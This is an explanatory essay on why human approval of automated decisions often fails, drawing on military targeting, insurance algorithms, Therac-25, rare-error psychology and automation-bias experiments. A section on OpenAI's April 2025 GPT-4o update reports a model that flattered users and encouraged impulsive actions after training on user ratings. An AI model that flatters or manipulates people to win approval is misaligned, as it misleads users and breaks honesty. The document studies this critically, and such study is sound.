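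Software could also check every target against outside sources before anyone approves it. Some targeting experts favour an automatic check against public services such as Google Maps, with a person examining any mismatch. This would suit a case like Minab because the check would run whether or not anyone was suspicious. Palantir's new function may do something similar, but the few anomalies it has caught do not show how many it missed. Its value also depends on whether it uses data from outside Maven.

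### The warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed

CNN's reporting suggests that some approvers were warned of a problem. Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence about potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Harici, a Turkish news site that also summarised CNN's findings, adds that a senior officer had to approve a target before it could go on a strike list. If these accounts are right, the approval step worked as designed until an officer had to act on a warning.

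The warnings were weaker evidence than they may sound. An alert about an old record is a reason to check the record again, but it doesn't show that a naval building has become a school. If most of the thousand targets carried the same alert, it would not have singled out Minab. The reports do not give how many targets carried the alert or establish whether lawyers and imagery specialists at later stages saw it.

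Two of CNN's sources said that the commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. An officer who insisted on rechecking every old record would have delayed an attack that the White House wanted to be immediate and overwhelming. Retired general Jack Shanahan, who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told reporters that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. That is a reasonable standard, but an organisation that wants its officers to meet it also has to make it possible for them to hold a target back.

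### What it costs to refuse

An approver who has doubts must weigh them against the reports, delays and questions that refusing may bring her. If she approves, any harm will fall mostly on someone else, and it may never be discovered.

Let p be the approver's estimate of the probability that an item is wrong, C the trouble she faces for refusing it, and L the trouble she faces if she approves it and it is wrong. If she considers only her own interests, she will refuse when p × L is greater than C. Suppose L is 50 and C is 5 on the same arbitrary scale. She will refuse anything she thinks has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If her manager introduces a target that raises C to 25, she will refuse only when the chance exceeds 50%, so she will approve an item she thinks has a 40% chance of being wrong.

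Most people also care about the claimant or the patient, so they will refuse more often than this calculation implies. But the organisation sets C and can raise it without changing the approver's screen or her formal powers.

### nH Predict and the length of a stay

One example is a dispute over nursing care in the United States. nH Predict is an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. It came from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, which used it for members of Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public health insurance for older Americans.

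In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers at naviHealth had set a target for staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. This leaves staff little freedom, because an employee with 50 patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days, may exceed the total of 1,000 days by only ten. One patient who needs ten extra days because a broken hip heals slowly would use up the whole allowance. Any other patient who stayed longer than predicted would then have to be offset by one who left early.

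A target like this might help identify employees who misjudge cases, because if the predictions are accurate on average, the actual total for a large group of patients should be close to the predicted total. A big difference would justify asking the employee for an explanation, but not punishing them, because they may have been right about patients for whom the algorithm was wrong. Once a target requires staff to agree with the algorithm's predictions, their agreement is also no longer evidence that the predictions are good.

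UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide that helps it inform families and care providers about what a patient may need, and says it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. Even if this accurately describes the formal procedure, it does not address the reported target, which could leave staff worse off for departing from the guide even when they have the authority to do so.

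The families of two members who had died sued in 2023. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises their allegation that the companies used nH Predict to deny care in violation of the insurance agreements. The court had earlier dismissed several other claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. According to Midpage's case summary, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), the remaining claims are that the insurer broke the terms of its coverage documents. In them, the insurer told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the case may depend on how much the people involved actually decided.

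On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of internal documents. Becker's reports in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that the plaintiffs won all or part of what they asked for in six of seven categories. According to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, the documents include records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement. In May the court moved the deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the plaintiffs can represent other members.

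By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). The court had not yet ruled on whether the company broke its agreements, so the staff target remains something reported by journalists and alleged.

### The testers' doubts at OpenAI

An organisation can also let people object but give their objections too little weight. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained the failure in a postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

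Before the launch, OpenAI tested the update with automated evaluations, safety tests and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". The automated results generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy.

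OpenAI then had to choose between favorable test results and its testers' vague doubts. It launched the update, which it described in its postmortem as "the wrong call". The developer and blogger Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. The testers had noticed something real, but the process gave them no way to stop the release. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on malicious users. A concern about the model's personality was only one consideration among several.

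The user data also had a weakness like the one at Minab. In the update, OpenAI trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it says can favour agreeable answers. Its A/B tests use the same kind of ratings, along with users' preferences and usage patterns, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to do well in the tests. The testers' impressions were valuable because they did not come from those ratings.

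OpenAI responded by promising to treat problems in areas such as deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would give hands-on testing more weight. For some updates, it planned to add a phase in which volunteers try the model and give feedback before the general release.

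These changes address the right weakness, but the postmortem does not specify who can block a launch or how strong a doubt must be to block one. It also examines only one launch, and the testers were right about that one. If experts feel that something is slightly off before most launches, and most of those launches go well, letting every doubt block a release would be unworkable. It would be more practical to delay the release until someone has investigated the doubt. In this case, a tester who disliked the model's tone could have asked for a day of conversations with users who were upset or making a risky decision, and the sycophancy would probably have been obvious.

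### Two questions for any approval step

Anyone who designs or audits an approval step can ask which errors the approver could detect from what is shown, and what happens to an approver who refuses.

The housing agency can list the ways a recommendation could be wrong and check whether the caseworker's screen would reveal each one. If the system has misread a payslip, she can see the error when the payslip is shown next to the recommendation. If the employer reported the wrong wage, every document in the file will repeat the mistake, and she can find it only by asking the claimant. If the system has missed a change in the law, she will need the current rule and the date of the version the system applied. If nothing on the screen would reveal an error, the approval step offers no protection against it and the agency needs a different barrier.

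To answer the second question, the agency needs to trace real refusals, such as the last 20 claims that caseworkers returned, and find out who received them, whether anyone looked at the payslips and whether the decision changed. It should also check how each Return affected the caseworker's own figures. If returned claims come back unchanged and count as her unfinished work in the meantime, she will soon learn to approve them.

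## Volume, time and rare errors

Suppose the housing agency fixes both problems by putting the payslips on the caseworker's screen and making sure that a colleague reworks every claim she returns. She can now catch the error over four-weekly pay, but she still has a long queue, and nearly all the recommendations in it are right.

### Five hundred claims a day

The number of errors that get past an approver is

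missed errors = N × p × (1 − h)

where N is the number of items, p is the error rate (the share of items reaching her that are wrong) and h is her catch rate. Say she receives 500 claims a day, 1% of the recommendations are wrong, and she catches 30% of those. Of the day's five errors she stops 1.5 on average and approves 3.5. Over 250 working days she approves 875 wrong decisions, and the log has her staff number against every one.

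If she also refuses 2% of the 495 sound recommendations, she makes 9.9 needless returns a day, so about 87% of the 11.4 claims she returns each day were right to begin with. Her colleague sends nearly nine in ten back unchanged, which teaches her to return fewer. If she stops returning claims altogether, the missed errors rise from 3.5 a day to five, while the agency sees only that fewer claims are coming back.

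She doesn't have much time to do better. Working eight hours without a break, she has 58 seconds for each of the 500 claims. If a proper comparison of payslips and recommendation takes five minutes, the claims need almost 42 hours, which is more than five people could provide working the same hours. The agency already knows the number of claims and staff, so it could do this calculation before it introduces the approval step. An investigator can do it afterwards in a minute or two.

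### The threshold for refusing

Even with plenty of time, an approver has to decide how suspicious a claim must look before she refuses it. Signal detection theory treats this threshold separately from her ability to tell correct claims from incorrect ones.

Each claim looks more or less wrong to the caseworker. Wrong recommendations look worse on average than sound ones, but some sound claims look odd and some wrong ones look normal. Her sensitivity is the distance between the average for wrong claims and the average for sound ones, measured in standard deviations. Her threshold is how wrong a claim must look before she refuses it. If she lowers it, she catches more errors but also returns more sound claims.

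The best threshold depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. She keeps the total cost lowest if she refuses a claim whenever

P(impression | wrong) / P(impression | sound) > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of refusing a sound item / cost of approving a wrong one]

The ratio (1 − p) / p rises from 1 when half of all items are wrong to 99 when 1% are wrong. If the consequences of mistakes stay the same, the reviewer then needs evidence 99 times as strong before a refusal is worthwhile.

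The reviewer catches 30% of wrong items and needlessly refuses 2% of sound ones, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 1.5 standard deviations. Her threshold is the best one if approving a wrong item is about 14 times as bad as refusing a sound one. The table keeps her sensitivity and that ratio fixed and changes only the error rate.

| Error rate | Catch rate | Sound items refused | Errors approved per 500 items |
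|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 31% | 7.4 |
| 1% | 30% | 2% | 3.5 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.02% | 0.5 |

The caseworker is equally perceptive in every row and always does what the costs justify. When the system improves from 10% wrong to 1% wrong, the errors that get through only halve, because she refuses far less often. At 0.1% wrong, she approves almost every error. That row is still the safest, so a low catch rate is not a reason to keep a worse system.

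If the agency assumes that the catch rate stays constant as errors become rarer, it will underestimate how many the caseworker misses. Suppose it measured a catch rate of 85% during a troublesome pilot, then improved the system until only 1% of recommendations were wrong. The agency would expect her to miss about 0.7 errors a day, but she would miss 3.5 because her catch rate would have fallen.

### Rare targets in the laboratory and the clinic

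Experiments on rare targets show people behaving much as the model predicts, even though real approvers don't calculate thresholds and the model assumes bell curves and a person who knows the error rate. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found the same effect in searches of baggage X-rays, mammograms and road scenes, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

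*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes a test that Wolfe's group also ran with radiologists. The radiologists read 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, and half of the mammograms showed cancer. The researchers then added the same 100 to a hospital's normal screening work over many months, so that cancer stayed rare. In the hospital, the radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, more than double the laboratory rate, and raised slightly fewer false alarms. The cancers were fairly subtle, and a laboratory session differs from a working day in more than the number of cancers. But a higher threshold for reporting cancer would produce both more misses and fewer false alarms, a combination that is harder to explain by carelessness alone.

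*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarer targets raised searchers' threshold for reporting a target by a large amount (1.8 standard deviations) but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Professional searchers were affected about as much as novices. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report the most extreme results and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

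The shift was also larger when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right. Such feedback repeatedly confirms that there was nothing to find. The caseworker gets uneven feedback, since she hears about her needless returns within days but about her missed errors only if a claimant appeals. Many approvers get almost no feedback, so laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect for them. In some tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback, rarity even leads them to define the rare category more broadly.

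A low overall catch rate can hide much lower rates for particular errors. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs's analysis of about 200 million trials from a phone game in which players search X-rays of luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Game players have less at stake than airport staff, but if approvers behave similarly, a caseworker could be good at spotting a common slip such as a misspelt name while usually missing an error that turns up twice a year.

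All of this evidence comes from people searching pictures. Comparing a recommendation with a set of payslips is a different task, so the size of the effect may differ.

### Attention over a shift

Rarity also makes the work dull. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people who watched a display for occasional signals were missing markedly more of them within half an hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the 75 years of research that followed. Training doesn't remove the problem. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a 2025 commentary, cites studies in which experienced lifeguards became significantly worse at detecting drowning within ten minutes of continuous watching.

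Psychologists disagree about how much of this decline is a loss of sensitivity. Some argue that watchers mostly become more reluctant to report a signal, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review from the same year. Unlike a lifeguard, an approver can't miss a claim's arrival, because it stays on the screen until she acts. But she can still look at it without taking it in.

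A recent experiment suggests that this second kind of lapse matters a great deal. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked people to find a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the trials, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare. The study had only 60 participants, who worked online and reported on their own attention.

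This is an alternative to the threshold explanation, but both could be right. Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback, and Caruso and colleagues found smaller threshold shifts without it, so mind wandering may have accounted for more of the result in the Dewis study. The difference matters to an employer because shorter stints and more varied work should help a caseworker whose mind drifts, but would do little for one who is paying attention and has concluded, correctly, that most odd-looking claims are fine.

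### Measuring what the approver contributes

An approver who should nearly always approve has little influence on the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure how little. In the simplest version, where the machine makes a recommendation and a person decides, the person's share is

responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

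Y is the machine's recommendation and Z is the final outcome. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A yes-or-no outcome has an entropy of 1 bit if both answers are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the recommendation is known. The ratio is 0 if the recommendations alone determine every outcome, which means the person has added nothing. It is 1 if knowing the recommendations doesn't help predict the outcomes.

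Suppose the housing system recommends paying half of all claims and refusing the other half, and the caseworker overrides 3% of each kind of recommendation. The total uncertainty about the outcome is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, the remaining uncertainty is −0.03 log₂ 0.03 − 0.97 log₂ 0.97, or about 0.19 bits, so the caseworker's share is about 0.19.

Douer and Meyer use "responsibility" to mean a person's average causal influence over many future cases, as distinct from her duties and legal liability. They argue that this influence is often small even when she has the final say, so a policy of keeping a human in the loop does not by itself ensure that the human has much influence.

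The score, like a count of overrides, doesn't show whether the influence does any good. Douer and Meyer avoid this problem by assuming a rational person who knows how reliable the machine is. They also assume stable conditions and leave out workload and stress, so an actual approver's contribution could differ considerably from the calculated one.

### A false alarm at the dairy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel with 30 milk containers and found a score of exactly zero. When a container runs out, a sensor alerts the control room, and the operator presses a button that flushes the container with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a container is empty when it still holds milk. Pressing the button then ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels.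 The operator could instead walk over, climb a ladder and look inside, which takes 15 minutes and costs about 750 shekels in lost production if the alert was right.

About one in 4,000 alerts is false. Operators estimated that, nine times out of ten, they could correctly remember whether a given container still held milk. When an operator thinks it does, the chance that the alert is false rises to about one in 440. At these prices, checking is worthwhile only if that chance is above roughly 13%. A rational operator therefore presses the button at every alert, even when it seems wrong. The alert fully determines the action, so the operator has no share in determining it.

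The researchers then described three incidents to five people at the factory. In one, an operator followed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator among the five thought this colleague had acted mostly correctly, but the shift supervisor, the chief financial officer and the quality manager held the colleague fully responsible. In another, an operator doubted an alert, went to check and found it was correct. The supervisor, the financial officer and a production worker held the operator responsible for the 15-minute delay. Five opinions are only anecdotal evidence, as Douer and colleagues acknowledge, but operators at this factory could evidently expect blame both for following a false alert and for taking time to check a correct one.

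The managers had a point about the ruined milk. The absent supervisor had filled that container only half an hour earlier, and a full one normally lasts four hours, so a phone call would have exposed the false alert. The zero is an average based on what operators usually remember, so it doesn't rule out catching this particular error. But the control room gets about 144 alerts a day, and an operator who phoned about each one would make nearly 3,900 calls a month to catch one fault. The control system could make the same check by comparing each alert with the time of the last refill.

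### Pressing P to proceed

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It often halted with a poorly explained error message, and the operator could press P to continue. Software faults caused it to give six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died. In Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, argues that operators restarted the machine so often, dozens or hundreds of times a day, that their confirmation became meaningless. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the standard investigation in 1993, give a lower figure, reporting that one therapist saw about 40 such faults on some days.

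Either number is enough for an operator to conclude that the messages are harmless. But habit was only part of the problem. In a 1985 accident in Ontario that Leveson and Turner describe, the display indicated that the machine had delivered no dose. The operator pressed P several times, and each press may have given the patient more radiation. An operator seeing her first error message that day could have believed the display and done the same.

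### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system the American health insurer Cigna used to check whether it accepted the tests and procedures on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If it didn't, a Cigna doctor signed a refusal to pay, because many states require a doctor's review before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former Cigna doctors said they signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files.

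Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple way to match billing codes without AI, and that it helped doctors get paid faster for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said the reviews happened after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them. But a patient whose claim Cigna denies may still have to pay the bill.

A doctor may be able to match codes in 1.2 seconds but cannot exercise medical judgement in that time, so the signature adds none, even when the claim needs it. Policyholders sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead. Since January 2025, California law has required a licensed clinician, rather than AI, to decide whether care is medically necessary, but it sets no minimum time for that decision.

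### Permission prompts in coding agents

Programmers who use AI agents now have a routine similar to the Therac-25 operator's. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. It also described approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, users were accepting 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

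Many users had also found ways to see fewer prompts. About half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Answering a prompt may also require more thought than its one line of text suggests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that to judge the next step, a user has to keep track of the agent's plan, its earlier actions and the current state of the task.

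Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

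The company had an interest in the result, because it published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and may have cared less about losing files than a programmer would at work. If hasty people also got through more prompts, they would make up more of the later responses, which would account for part of the fall from 17% to 5%. Human approval still doesn't look dependable at 13.6%, but the figure could be much higher for a programmer guarding her own database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It conceded in its earlier article that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

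### What a high approval rate proves

A high approval rate, like a count of approvals, proves very little on its own, although critics often cite it as proof that nobody is checking. The caseworker in the 500-claim example approves 97.7% of recommendations, close to the figure for Claude Code, and her 11.4 daily refusals could include all five errors or none. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect approver would approve 99.9% of commands.

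Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission requests, so they are clearly willing to refuse things. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because a programmer can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as its length or choice of tools, while most single commands are routine.

An approval rate becomes informative once the organisation knows the error rate, because an approver can't catch more errors than she refuses items:

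catch rate ≤ (1 − approval rate) / error rate

If a check of old files shows that 10% of recommendations were wrong, and staff rejected only 3% of all recommendations, they caught at most 30% of the errors. If only 1% were wrong, staff with the same 97% approval rate could have caught all of the errors or none of them.

Review time can be stronger evidence than approval rate. If a file takes at least two minutes to read and the log shows it was open for four seconds, the approver did not read it. A long review time proves less, because the file may be open on the screen while she answers the phone.

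Even an approval rate of 100% may reflect good judgement. The dairy operator who accepts every alert is following the best available policy, and the approval step adds nothing. To tell whether a more careful approver would have caught real errors, someone has to find out which approved items were wrong, either by reworking a sample or by planting known errors among the real items (seeded errors).

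## Why people accept a wrong answer from a machine

Even with plenty of time and both payslips on her screen, the caseworker may approve the wrongful refusal. According to the recommendation, the claimant earned 2,300 euros in May. She finds two payslips for 1,150 euros with May dates, sees that they add up to that total, and clicks Approve. If she had seen the payslips first, she would have had to work out a monthly income herself, and she might have started by asking how often this employer pays.

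Because she saw the answer first, she was confirming a figure instead of working one out. Confirming was quicker because she could stop as soon as something matched, and the payslips matched the system's mistake. The two pay dates, four weeks apart, were on the screen throughout, but she had no reason to think about them. Psychologists call the pull of a first number or opinion "anchoring". People also defer to AI more when they find its answer hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education.

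### Bias, inattention and reasonable trust

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides mistakes caused by automation bias into errors of commission, where a professional follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. The caseworker makes an error of commission when she approves the refusal with the payslips in front of her. If the claimant also qualified for a disability supplement and she never considered it because the system hadn't mentioned it, that would be an error of omission.

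Inattention can also lead a caseworker to approve a wrong recommendation. An inattentive caseworker never compares the payslips with the recommendation, while a biased one compares them and sides with the machine. The log looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart someone has to know what the caseworker would have concluded alone.

Siding with the machine can also be sensible. Suppose the system is right about 95% of claims, the caseworker working alone is right about 80%, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 decisions to pay or refuse, they will disagree 230 times. The system will be right in 190 of those disagreements and the caseworker in 40. If these track records are all she has to go on, her best policy is to side with the system every time, even though she will then approve 40 errors that she had spotted.

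Deferring to a system becomes a bias when a reviewer has better evidence than the system's track record and still accepts its answer. If she has noticed that the claimant gets thirteen payments a year, she can explain exactly where the system went wrong, and she should trust her own judgment. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) uses the neutral term "cognitive deference" for giving a recommendation more weight than one's own assessment. Whether deference is appropriate depends on how good the recommendation is and on the person's grounds for accepting it. An investigator therefore can't conclude that there was automation bias just because someone accepted a wrong answer.

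### Doctors who gave up right answers

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

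Neither figure measures unaided reading, so the gap between them combines the help from good suggestions with the harm from bad ones. But radiologists would probably get more than one mammogram in five right on their own. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study that found the same weakness in experienced physicians, who failed to overrule wrong advice on mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases.

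A newer experiment separates the two effects by recording each doctor's answer before showing them the AI's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering alone, the physicians saw the answer of an AI system called CORA and the sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

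Physicians kept their answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong. Chanda and colleagues take this as a sign that the physicians used some judgment, since blind deference would have left hardly any right answers. But the result depended heavily on how physicians judged the cited sources. They kept 23 of 25 right answers when they thought none of the sources supported CORA, and only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

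The physicians decided for themselves which sources were supportive, so this comparison doesn't prove that the citations changed their minds. Questions where a wrong answer has convincing sources may just be harder. Either way, an approver is most likely to accept errors that come with evidence that looks convincing.

### When the machine gives reasons

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment, led from Harvard Business School, that tested whether approvers spot flaws more easily when a system explains its recommendation. In the experiment, 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 real submissions to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, a platform that supports social ventures. The researchers randomly assigned evaluators to work alone, to see a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or to see the recommendation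 with a written rationale.

Evaluators given AI recommendations were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a submission than those without them. Adding a rationale made no significant difference when the model based its recommendation on objective criteria. On subjective criteria, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale, and experts were as susceptible as everyone else. A plausible reason is that people can check a factual argument against the submission, but not a fluent argument about quality.

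A rationale of this kind also isn't a record of how the model reached its recommendation. GPT-4 produces both by predicting text, so an evaluator may find the reasons sound even when the recommendation is wrong for some other reason.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, analysed 3,002 screening decisions. Both groups with AI screened better than evaluators working alone, but adding rationales did not improve quality further, even though evaluators agreed with the AI more often. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a newer version in which only the bare recommendations improved decisions, while the rationales led evaluators to reject more ideas that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The researchers attribute this to persuasive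 text replacing checking and suppressing "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects bad advice.

The computer-mouse records are consistent with this. Evaluators who clicked more while considering a recommendation to fail a submission on objective grounds were more likely to override it. Looking harder may have helped them find mistakes, or they may have already disagreed and been looking for reasons.

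Expertise protected people better in a study of skin lesions by Xu and colleagues. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), wrong AI diagnoses lowered lay participants' accuracy by 14.6% when they saw the diagnosis alone and by 21.1% when a language model had added an explanation. Primary care physicians were much harder to mislead. Explanations did not make them significantly more accurate than the diagnosis alone did, but their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Doctors can check an explanation of a mole against medical knowledge, which may be why expertise helped more here than in judging the promise of a health venture.

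Medical training does not always stop people from accepting a machine's wrong answer. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when a biased AI advised them and explained its advice. The explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

An explanation can also provoke the wrong suspicion. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, summarises research in which an AI system read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants overrode it 4.5 points more often when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" and "she" than when it highlighted words relevant to the job. They suspected gender bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI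 Decision Making* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from an experiment on parole decisions, where explanations specifically about the AI's fairness led to fairer decisions. These explanations gave participants information directly relevant to the fault they were supposed to correct.

### Recruiters and bankers with a discriminatory adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct an AI that discriminates. For the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that measured whether they would repay money. The researchers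 could therefore pay each professional according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

One group of professionals worked without AI. A second group saw grades from a "fair" model, which ignored gender and nationality. A third saw grades from a "generic" model, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

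The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic, discriminatory one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians, so their oversight did not remove the bias that the model introduced.

But even when the model graded one applicant well above the other, these people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following either model throughout. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore explain their behavior as "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. A weak influence can still change outcomes if it pushes many people in the same direction.

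The professionals earned money for picking productive or trustworthy applicants but nothing for treating applicants fairly, which may have affected the result. Many real employers create a similar conflict. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. That would have helped here, because a warning that a model may discriminate doesn't identify which of 12 choices to change.

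In an American laboratory experiment on hiring, people imitated a biased AI more strongly, as the headline of HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* indicates. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal their own unconscious associations. People evidently follow a biased adviser more in some set-ups than in others.

### Forming a view before seeing the answer

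If seeing the answer first is the problem, the agency could hide the recommendation until the caseworker has recorded her own decision. This is one type of "cognitive forcing", which means designing a system so that people think before they rely on it. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021), 199 people online were shown pictures of meals and asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI made suggestions and misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

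Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to see it. The table gives the results for identifying the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
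| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of people who answered correctly, though people with forcing still did much worse than people with no AI. Forcing did not significantly improve scores across all the questions. The AI was wrong on only a quarter of them, so the improvement on those questions should have raised the overall score by nearly five points. It rose by one, probably because participants with forcing also rejected a few more correct suggestions.

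Participants handled wrong suggestions best when they used the designs they liked and trusted least. Most of the benefit went to people who enjoy effortful thinking. If an agency lets staff choose their own screen design, those who most need the protection may therefore lose it.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial, published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. As the researchers cut the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and the researchers had deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues, but physicians still did not reliably override it. Only one physician in eight mentioned unprompted that the AI had deteriorated. When the researchers asked directly,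 37.5% did.

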